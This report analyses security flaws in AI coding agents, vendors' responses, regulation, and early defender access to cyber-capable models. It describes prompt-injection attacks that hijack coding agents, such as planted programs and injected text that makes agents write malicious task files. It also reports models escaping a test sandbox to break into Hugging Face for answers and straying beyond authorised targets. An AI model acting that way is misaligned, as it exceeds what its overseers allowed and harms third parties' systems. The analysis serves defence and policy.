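CISA asks vendors to publish a threat model that states what they are protecting and from whom, and reflects how customers will use the product. Developers use coding agents on strangers' code every day, so the threat model has to cover malicious projects. It should state which programs a project can start, whether trusting a folder covers later changes to it, and what stays protected after the agent has followed an injected instruction.

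Several vendors have used their threat models to reject reports of flaws, on the grounds that the user had trusted the folder. Antigravity users had little choice but to trust it, because if they declined, the chat window stayed on a loading message. Vendors should date each version of their threat model so that researchers can check whether an exclusion existed before they reported a flaw.

A secure release also needs safe defaults. By default, Antigravity let the model judge which terminal commands were safe, and Embrace The Red found that it had no approval step for MCP tools. CISA compares safe defaults to the seatbelts in every new car, and prefers them to hardening guides, which list settings that customers should change themselves. A coding agent with safe defaults wouldn't let a downloaded project start programs, and would ask before changing any file that another program will run.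 Users could loosen these limits, but would see regular warnings until they restored them.

A default limit also has to work. Mindgard got past Antigravity's ban on access outside the project while the ban was on, so the vendor needs to test each limit against every tool the agent has.

For testing, CISA recommends independent assessments and suggests that vendors work with customers on red-team exercises, in which hired attackers try to break into the product under realistic conditions. A coding agent should undergo both before launch, with the same tools and default settings that users will get. A week of such testing would probably have found a flaw that an outside firm finds within a day of launch.

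Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are a poor substitute. They usually cover products that are already public, and the vendor decides what qualifies. Google told Mindgard that it accepted only the first report of a vulnerability, which ruled out anything on its list of known issues. CISA asks for a disclosure policy that doesn't depend on rewards. The policy should permit testing of all the vendor's products, protect researchers who follow it from legal action, and let them publish after a set time.

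Vendors should also test their products against every attack that researchers have published on similar products. This takes little work, because the researchers have already found the attacks. Antigravity would have failed such a test on the Windsurf flaws alone. GhostApproval, which used a decades-old trick with symbolic links, worked on all six products that Wiz tested.

Before installing a new version of the agent or a plugin, software on the user's machine should check that the files match what the vendor or marketplace approved, a check that was missing in Plugin4Shell. A valid signature shows only that the files came from the vendor's release process. An attacker inside that process can get a malicious version signed, so CISA also asks vendors to secure their build systems.

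Finally, the vendor should publish an advisory and a CVE entry for every confirmed flaw, including its root cause. CISA warns against holding a high number of CVEs against a vendor, since it can also come from thorough testing. CISA also dismisses the worry that such openness gives attackers a roadmap, saying that attackers are doing fine without one. That argument is more convincing once a fix is available, and Embrace The Red left the details of its attack texts out of its post on Antigravity.

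### How vendors have handled reports

*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) is useful for comparing vendors because the security firm Cymulate reported much the same mistake to four of them. When a program on Windows tries to run Git without giving its full location, Windows may look in the current folder first. A malicious project can therefore include a program with Git's filename, and the agent will run it. This attack worked on GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app. Copilot ran the planted program before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

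Cursor's terminal tool had a similar flaw involving a different helper program, but the attacker didn't need to plant that program. Injected text could get the agent to create it, because the agent's file-writing tool turned encoded text into a working program without asking the user. The program ran after the user restarted the terminal tool and sent a message.

Cursor closed the report after eight days, saying that findings requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector". This ignored that its own agent could create the program. OpenAI replied that an attacker who can replace Git on a computer already has access to that computer. That would be a good answer to an attack that replaced the installed copy of Git, but this one only needs an extra file in a folder that the developer downloads.

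GitHub paid a reward, rated the flaw low severity and did not commit to fixing it. Its policy is not to publish low-severity reports, so users would not have learned of the flaw from GitHub. Google accepted the report as valid but had released no patch by the time Cymulate published. The following month, Cursor said it had fixed the similar flaw that Mindgard had found in its editor.

Cymulate's fifth report was about Kiro, AWS's editor. Injected text could make Kiro's agent write a task file that ran a command the next time someone opened the project. AWS now requires approval before the agent changes such files. It also published an advisory, assigned a CVE number and corrected its documentation, which is close to what CISA asks for.

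Google's restrictive settings failed again in early 2026. Antigravity's file-search tool passed search text to another program without checking it, so an attacker could add an option that made that program run files. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack bypassed Strict Mode, which limits network access, blocks writes outside the project and keeps commands in a sandbox. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security told Google about the flaw on 6 January, and that Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a reward.

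The table puts these cases beside others from 2025 and 2026. The days run from the first report to the vendor's fix.

| Product and flaw | Reported by | Days to a fix | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, new MCP servers starting without approval | Abu's team | 1 | Accepted the report |
| Claude Code Action, check on who can start the agent | RyotaK | 4 | Accepted the report, but related problems took until April |
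| Claude Code, projects approving their own MCP servers | Donenfeld and Vanunu | 19 | Accepted the report |
| Cline, agent that sorted issues | Khan | 39 | Gave no reply until Khan published |
| Cursor, DuneSlide | Ravia | 42 | Rejected the reports, then reopened them |
| Antigravity, file search | Pillar Security | 53 | Accepted the report and paid a reward |
| Amazon Q, GhostApproval | Wiz | 83 | Accepted the report |
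| Antigravity, GhostApproval | Wiz | 85 | Accepted the report |
| Cursor, GhostApproval | Wiz | 34 or 98 | Accepted the report |
| Kiro, task file | Kalendarov and colleagues | Fixed, date not given | Published an advisory and a CVE entry |
| Claude Code, GhostApproval | Wiz | Disputed | Rejected the report, later said that a warning already existed |
| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, settings changed after approval | Mindgard | No fix | All three vendors closed the reports |
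| Cursor CLI, planted program | Kalendarov and colleagues | No fix by June 2026 | Closed the report after 8 days |
| Codex app, planted program | Kalendarov and colleagues | No fix by June 2026 | Closed the report as not applicable |
| Copilot CLI, planted program | Kalendarov and colleagues | No fix promised | Paid a reward and rated the flaw low |
| Antigravity, global settings | Mindgard | No date given | Closed the report, then reopened it |
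| Augment, GhostApproval | Wiz | No fix after 146 days | Acknowledged the report |
| Windsurf, GhostApproval | Wiz | No fix after 128 days | Acknowledged the report after 113 days |
| Copilot, Plugin4Shell | AIR | No fix by 21 September 2026 | Said that GitHub blocks the misleading names |
| Gemini CLI, planted program | Kalendarov and colleagues | No fix by June 2026 | Accepted the report as valid |
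| Gemini CLI, Plugin4Shell | AIR | Never | Is retiring the product |

Cursor has two figures for GhostApproval because of the conflicting dates for its fix, 2 April and 5 June.

Researchers chose which of these cases to publish, so the table can't be used to rank vendors. Once a vendor accepted a report, it usually fixed the flaw within about three months, but most rejected reports led to no fix. Cursor fixed one flaw in a day and dismissed another that its own agent could exploit.

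Gemini CLI is the only product in this report whose maker is retiring it with a known flaw. CISA asks vendors to discourage use of unsafe old features and to warn users repeatedly when a product is in an unsafe state. A retired agent could display such a warning each time it starts, or stop installing plugins.

### Objections

Many of the flaws in the table are ordinary programming mistakes that a test can find reliably. For example, a tester can place a program named after Git in a folder and see whether the agent runs it. Vendors can fairly say that no test covers every use, because an agent reads free text and runs on machines with different tools and settings. Prompt injection is especially hard to rule out. Adaptive attacks have broken most published defences against it, so a clean result before launch wouldn't prove that a model resists it. A better test is to assume that the attack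 succeeds and check what the agent can then reach.

A vendor that delays a release may lose users to one that doesn't, and Wiz describes vendors as shipping quickly to capture a hot market. In Fortune (2025), John Cranney of the security training company Secure Code Warrior says that vendors are adding features rapidly although nobody has solved prompt injection, and that each new kind of input gives attackers another way in.

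CISA wants vendors to put security before features and speed to market. It admits that this may raise development costs and that small companies may struggle, but it expects lower maintenance costs in the long run. It gives no figures, so vendors have little reason to be persuaded by the savings alone.

A vendor could often avoid delaying a release by leaving out the unsafe feature. Google could have launched Antigravity with MCP tools turned off until it had built an approval step for them. Embrace The Red called the necessary repairs relatively simple. Large customers can also change vendors' incentives by asking, before they buy, how a vendor handles vulnerability reports, as both CISA and Cymulate recommend. Individual developers have less influence, which is one reason to set a legal minimum for all vendors.

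Few of the measures above need more prompts. A program can look for Git only in its installed location and compare an update with the approved version without involving the user. AWS did add a prompt to Kiro, but only for files that can run code, which an agent seldom needs to change. Limiting prompts matters because good evidence supports the complaint that users ignore constant ones. Most of Anthropic's hired testers approved an obviously dangerous command, and CISA also warns about alert fatigue.

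Some vendors argue that users must judge what they open, which is partly right because running a stranger's program is risky with or without an agent. Even CISA says only that the burden shouldn't fall "solely" on the customer. But users can't judge a project without accurate information and a chance to decide. Copilot CLI ran the planted program before it showed the trust dialog. Antigravity's dialog warned of unsafe actions that could steal or destroy data, which hardly prepares users for a backdoor that remains after they delete the project. Reading code is also one of the main reasons to use an agent, and developers may want its help to find out whether a project is safe.

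### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices compulsory for software and connected devices on the EU market. Manufacturers have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of a product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

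- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

The report goes to a national computer security response team and normally, at the same time, to the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the online tool for submitting it. Shortly before the deadline, the Commission said the platform was still being tested and would be ready on time.

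Most flaws in the table would not have required a report, because researchers found them and no one is known to have exploited them. The unauthorised Cline release in February looks more like a severe incident, but it came before the reporting duty began. The tampered Claude Code extension came seven weeks after the duty began, but it is less clear who would have had to report it, because Anthropic makes the extension and Cursor ran the marketplace that delivered the malicious copies.

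Whether the Act covers an agent depends mainly on where the software runs. The Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download or install, but generally not software that runs remotely. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, makes the same distinction between a downloaded app and a web application. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity on a developer's laptop should therefore fall within the Act. An agent that a developer uses only through a website probably doesn't.

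An installed agent usually sends its requests to a model on the vendor's servers. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's servers for Claude Code seem to fit that description. It is less clear whether the Act covers another company's model when Cursor uses it, since Cursor didn't design that model. The guidance excludes the manufacturer's internal systems, such as its build pipeline and the servers that distribute security updates.

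The Act can also cover open-source agents. Someone who gives away software and accepts donations is usually outside its scope, so many hobbyists who publish MCP servers should be exempt. But free software can count as a commercial product if its maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. A company that gives away an agent to sell access to its models might therefore have the same duties as one that charges for the agent.

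A manufacturer must also exercise due diligence over the open-source components it builds into a product. This matters because many AI editors are based on VS Code. Kiro inherited from VS Code the feature that runs a task when a folder opens, and AWS would have to consider what that feature allows once an agent can write the task.

From December 2027, the rules on risk assessment could have the largest effect on these tools. Orrick explains that a manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. It has to reach a level of security appropriate to the risks. If the available measures can't achieve this, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

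That would make it harder for a vendor to dismiss a hostile project as outside its threat model, or to list code execution by prompt injection as a known issue and carry on. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable in a coding agent, which regulators haven't yet had to decide. The Commission says it may publish further guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

Manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly for as long as they support them, and consider whether new threats call for new tests. A vendor that ignored a published attack on a rival's product would struggle to meet that standard.

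The Act normally requires at least five years of support, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. Vendors may argue that coding agents become outdated quickly, so the required length of support for them is uncertain.

Addleshaw Goddard says that products already on the market by 11 December 2027 are generally subject to these requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick adds that even then, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. Adding a built-in browser or an auto mode to an older agent might well qualify, but a minor repair probably wouldn't.

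The reporting duty has no such exception for older products. It also continues after support ends, while the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. If Google learned that criminals were using Plugin4Shell against Gemini CLI, it would have to report this even if it had retired the tool.

### NIST and OWASP

The US standards agency NIST publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for building software safely. CISA recommends it and asks vendors to publish which practices they follow for which products. The framework is voluntary and isn't a checklist. One example it gives is defining security requirements and verifying them at fixed points in development. For a coding agent, one requirement could be that no version ships while a known symbolic-link attack still works on it.

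CISA says that following the framework isn't enough, because attackers may tamper with a product while the vendor is still building it. It recommends that vendors also protect their own systems with a programme such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI companion to the development framework. It deals mainly with how companies develop models, so it has less guidance on the harness, where most of the flaws in the table were.

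OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It also lists giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools, compromised add-ons and unexpected code execution. These lists are a sensible starting point for a vendor's testers, but they name kinds of risk and don't certify products.

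OWASP's guidance is that revealing the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, isn't the real risk. Mindgard disagrees and considers the prompt sensitive, because it can show an attacker how the product works and which wording the model will obey. The sentence in Antigravity's system prompt about following rules without exception helped Mindgard write its attack.

OWASP has the better case. Mindgard could recover the application's instructions from files on the user's computer, and Embrace The Red credits another researcher with publishing a copy of the prompt within about a week of launch. Google could hardly have kept the prompt secret, but it could have made the harness block writes outside the project.

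## How early defender access works and what it has found

A secure coding agent protects the people who install it, but the model inside it can still help an attacker break into other people's software. Early defender access is vendors' main response to this risk.

Coding models are useful for hacking because hacking is largely programming. To find a flaw, someone has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it will do with unexpected input, and run it to check. A model that can fix bugs can already do most of this. An exploit, which turns a flaw into a working attack, is also a program. It either gives the attacker access or it doesn't, so a model can keep revising it, just as it revises code until a test passes.

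OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a tool, since renamed Codex Security, that reads a whole project and writes a threat model for it. The tool compares past and new code changes with that model, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, and attaches a patch for a person to review. All of this except the patch would also be useful to an attacker.

Scores on hacking tests rose along with coding ability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden target) in August 2025. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for coding, solved 76%. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws.

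The vendors check who is asking because they can't tell defenders from attackers by the wording of their requests. A defender has to try an attack to confirm that a patch stops it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked for a test exploit for a published flaw in React, a library for building web pages. The default version of GPT-5.5 flagged the chat as a possible risk and directed the user to the application for trusted access.

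### Who gets in and what they can do

OpenAI opened its first programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. gu-log's *GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how it worked in April. Individuals verified themselves on a website, and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. Only users with the highest level of verification could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse a finished program without its source code.

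By June, OpenAI was calling its work with defenders Daybreak. In August it split the programme into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models had been refusing many defenders' legitimate requests.

Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's usual filters. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) lists Daybreak Blue's uses as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, offers models that OpenAI has trained for hacking, so that members can build exploits and simulate attacks.

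A model can still refuse requests after the filters are removed, because it learned to refuse them in training. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's protection for stored passwords and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused even under Daybreak Blue, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of such advanced requests in OpenAI's internal test, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). A Blue member who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may therefore still be refused help, and some researchers complain that this leaves them worse off than attackers.

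Vetting a person or company once doesn't stop them from misusing the model later, or a thief from stealing their login. For GPT-6 Cyber, the current Red model, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved networks by default and limits requests that could severely harm essential services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also monitors whether the model's actions stay within what the user has authorised. Members can use the model through Codex, which has had sandbox flaws.

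When Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to vetted partners and did not release it to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts twelve major technology partners at the start and about 150 more organisations later, in over 15 countries. Anthropic relied on vetting partners and on classifiers that monitored their use of the model. In June it publicly released a version of Mythos with safeguards, called Claude Fable 5. By November, Shao was describing Glasswing as giving vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block, which makes the project more like Daybreak.

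*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program on 2 September. The program is open to governments and trusted partners. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence* reports that members may give the tools only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, and must protect accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. The first members were government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on. Google says more than 650 partners take part.

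Fairwind started with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a cheaper model that Google pairs with a harness called CodeMender to find flaws, write patches and check them. At the end of September, Google added its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Fairwind's defenders and Google's internal teams get a version without cyber guardrails, and paying developers and subscribers will later get one with them. Google has published one result from outside its own systems, a critical flaw in hospital software that exposed patients' information. It did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

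### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic has published two separate totals for Glasswing. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports 23,019 findings from that scan, of which Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance counts the flaws reported to open-source maintainers as part of the 10,000, but they appear to come from the separate scan.

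Only the open-source scan has public figures on what happened next. The later figures in the table come from VulnCheck, a vulnerability-tracking company that examined Anthropic's public ledger in September.

| Open-source findings | May to June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Withdrawn | No figure | 245 |
| Confirmed fixed | 97 | 202 |
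| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 8% |

Between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 950 more flaws, while confirmed fixes grew by 105. By September, about nine in ten findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic had also withdrawn more findings than were confirmed fixed, though a maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

Maintainers patched a larger share of the serious flaws. According to a press report on longform.social, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then, or 14%. If these 530 are among the same 1,596, maintainers had patched only about 2% of the less serious ones, so they seem to have prioritized the dangerous flaws.

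Some of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so published flaws lag well behind what the model has found. But the convention doesn't delay repairs, so it can't explain why so few of the reported flaws had fixes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is sceptical of the whole account. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The ledger partly addresses his complaint, since outsiders can now follow individual reports. They still can't check the findings Anthropic has yet to report, which make up most of the headline number.

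It is also hard to say how many attacks the programme has prevented. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries, with one confirmed attack. Low exploitation could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers never wanted most of them. The similar rates favour the second explanation, since flaws that defenders caught early should have a lower exploitation rate than average.

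### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026. The company announced 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to the machine.

Press accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched everything. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* makes a similar claim, but according to the article, maintainers had patched only 61 flaws. The confusion comes from the word "patch". OpenAI's system wrote a candidate patch for each of the 948 flaws, but a candidate patch protects users only after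 the Linux maintainers accept it and users install it.

Mozilla rated all 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, which gives outside confirmation that they are real. OpenAI sent Mozilla proposed patches and tests that reproduced the flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, which closely follows OpenAI's announcement, says Mozilla began adding fixes soon after the reports arrived. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says Mozilla had released fixes for "many" of them. These accounts suggest that some or most of the flaws, but not all, had fixes at launch. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were worse than Mozilla had thought.

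Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the single mid-October run that produced the Linux figures. AI agents first picked out the 7% of the kernel that matters for security and that an ordinary user's programs can reach. Other agents then searched that code for flaws, tried to trigger each flaw in a virtual machine, and wrote exploits for the most promising ones.

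| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Different flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Flaws nobody had known about | 588 |
| Critical findings that OpenAI had reported, with candidate patches | 304 |
| Flaws with a patch in the main Linux code after 10 days | 61 |

Another 43 flaws had patches waiting for inclusion, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299 more. These numbers don't measure how well maintainers responded to OpenAI, because 360 of the 948 flaws were already known and someone else may have reported many of the ones that maintainers fixed in those 10 days. If all 304 reports concern flaws among the 948, they cover about a third of them, and OpenAI was still working on the rest.

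All 948 are local flaws, which means an attacker needs an account or a running program on the machine before using one to gain root access, the highest level of control. That makes them less dangerous than flaws that work over the internet. But an attacker who has hijacked a coding agent already has a program running under the developer's ordinary account, and could use a local flaw to gain root access.

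In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but OpenAI's researchers found that 20 had gained root access through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* that some of the first patches contained redundant code, might have slowed the kernel, or missed variants of the same flaw. Later versions were better, and some revealed problems in fixes written by human experts.

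The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. A similar run in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about $514,000 and produced exploits for 166 flaws, at about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months, even though maintainers had been repairing the kernel all summer. OpenAI also tried a hardened version of Linux with less code exposed to attack, and got 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. If that total covers the whole search, hardening greatly reduced the number of usable flaws but did little to raise the cost of each.

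These are OpenAI's own measurements. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, evaluates the model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% and 85% of the time. Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection, with 52% against 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

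OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI says a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Irregular's result is compatible with the rating, because GPT-6 Cyber has had further training in this work and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". But the result suggests that well-protected systems still withstood attacks by the general model in September.

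A model this capable also has to stay within the job its user gives it. In July, two OpenAI models left the isolated environment of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI has since built a test in which the model must attack one service and leave easier nearby targets alone. GPT-6 Cyber strayed in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions and in none with them. Its predecessor strayed in 5.51% of runs without them. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI refused to explain what happened in the 0.07% of runs or to say whether the model had touched any real systems.

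### Reviews by European agencies

Some public agencies have tested how early access helps organisations that don't sell AI. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that ENISA gained access to OpenAI's models in July 2026, after months of asking. The agency used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use. The worst, with a severity score of 8.8, was in a tool for tracking vulnerabilities. The tool didn't check whether a password-reset link had already been used, so an attacker with a used link could take over the account. All four flaws now have fixes.

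On 5 September, CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, published six flaws in MikroTik's router software. Its researchers directed the AI models and tested every suspected flaw on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had observed.

In November, ENISA and CERT-EU reported on a larger review of 27 software projects, for which they used models from several companies. According to OpenAI's summary, maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. That rate is much higher than the reputation of AI-written bug reports would suggest.

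The 95% applies only to issues that maintainers had assessed. OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the models raised in total, and if the agencies sent the most convincing ones first, the rate for the rest could be lower. It also doesn't say who chose the 27 projects. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, or how many of the 84 an attacker could use. OpenAI has an interest in quoting it, although the maintainers, not OpenAI, confirmed the issues.

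The ENISA and CERT Polska cases involved only a handful of flaws, compared with 26,153 findings, but they are the clearest examples here of flaws that went from discovery to a released fix. In both cases, a few specialists handled the flaws and checked the results themselves.

### Where patching falls behind

The first delay is sorting reports. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high or critical flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to a count by the research organisation Epoch AI cited in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

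Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, described the work of handling AI-generated reports in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. In early 2026 he stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were AI-generated nonsense. Later reports were mostly accurate, but good reports take longer to assess, hours or days each. The maintainer has to decide whether a real bug is also a security flaw, which the models still judge poorly, and people running the same tools often report the same bug. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but the reports seldom include a fix.

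Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. More discoveries won't help these projects, and may hurt them if a serious flaw is queued behind fifty minor ones. Vendors have begun to respond. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic says it is shifting its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

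Early signs suggest that this backlog can shrink. In his kernel update of 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said he had heard that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. Linux has many more developers than most open-source projects, so the same may not happen for a library with a single volunteer maintainer.

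Repair also seems to go faster when a company scans its own code, because nobody has to persuade a stranger to act. TestingCatalog reports that between March and June, people using Codex Security marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed across over 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's software automatically counted more than 500,000 others as fixed. These figures don't give a repair rate without the total number of findings, and the automatic count could include code that someone changed for another reason.

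The last delay is between releasing a fix and getting it onto people's machines. Attackers can see from a patch where the flaw was, and a capable model can help them exploit it. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves, but a Linux fix has to pass from the maintainers to each distribution and then to whoever runs the machine.

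Many organisations are slow to patch. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. For half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data for early 2026, the first known attack came within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier. About 23% were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, when no update schedule would have been fast enough.

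The published results for Glasswing and GPT-6 Cyber count the fixes maintainers have made, but not the machines that have installed them. After the Linux run, OpenAI advised administrators of systems without the latest patches to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account can take full control. It recommends sandboxes and other isolation to limit the damage until the patches are installed.

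## The dispute over a duty to give defenders early access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each chose to give defenders early access to powerful models, and each decides who gets it. People disagree about whether vendors owe defenders this access, and whether a private company should decide who receives it. Most of the argument is about a moral duty rather than a legal one, and how much of that duty to turn into rules.

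### The argument in four steps

1. A model that can find and exploit flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so releasing it puts other people's systems at greater risk.
2. Defenders can reduce that risk, but they need time to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs.
3. Before the release, only the vendor can give them that time, because nobody else has the model.
4. Anyone who is about to put others at risk, and can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost, should do so.

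The conclusion depends on step 4, which advocates tend to leave unstated. The same reasoning applies to a quarry that warns its neighbours before blasting. The duty is limited to what a vendor can do at "reasonable cost". That could include delaying a model for two months and losing some revenue, but not waiting until all software is safe, because the model would never be released.

Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the AI security company Aisle, defends step 1 well, although she opposes most restrictions. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), she says the best state hackers already have these abilities. The worry is that a capable model makes years of expertise available to many more people.

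Others doubt that a single release changes much. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says companies that couldn't get Mythos ran other models on their own code and found many flaws. Attackers could presumably have used other models too, in which case withholding Mythos kept little from them.

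But a new model can sometimes do what its predecessor couldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of its target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

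The test shows a large difference between two successive models, which supports step 1. It doesn't prove that Astra could break into any well-run company, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake made the internal services easier to reach than intended.

Whether a vendor has a duty to give defenders early access may depend on the model. *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, from the software industry association BSA, proposes a phased release only for models that allow substantially more sophisticated hacking than those already available. By that test, a vendor whose new model only matches a rival's public model would have no such duty.

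Step 3 stops being true once the model is released, because rivals then decide when attackers get something comparable. Governments can also impose a delay. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that such controls can only be temporary. They also say that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. A water utility, for instance, still has to install its own patches even if a vendor gives it time and tools.

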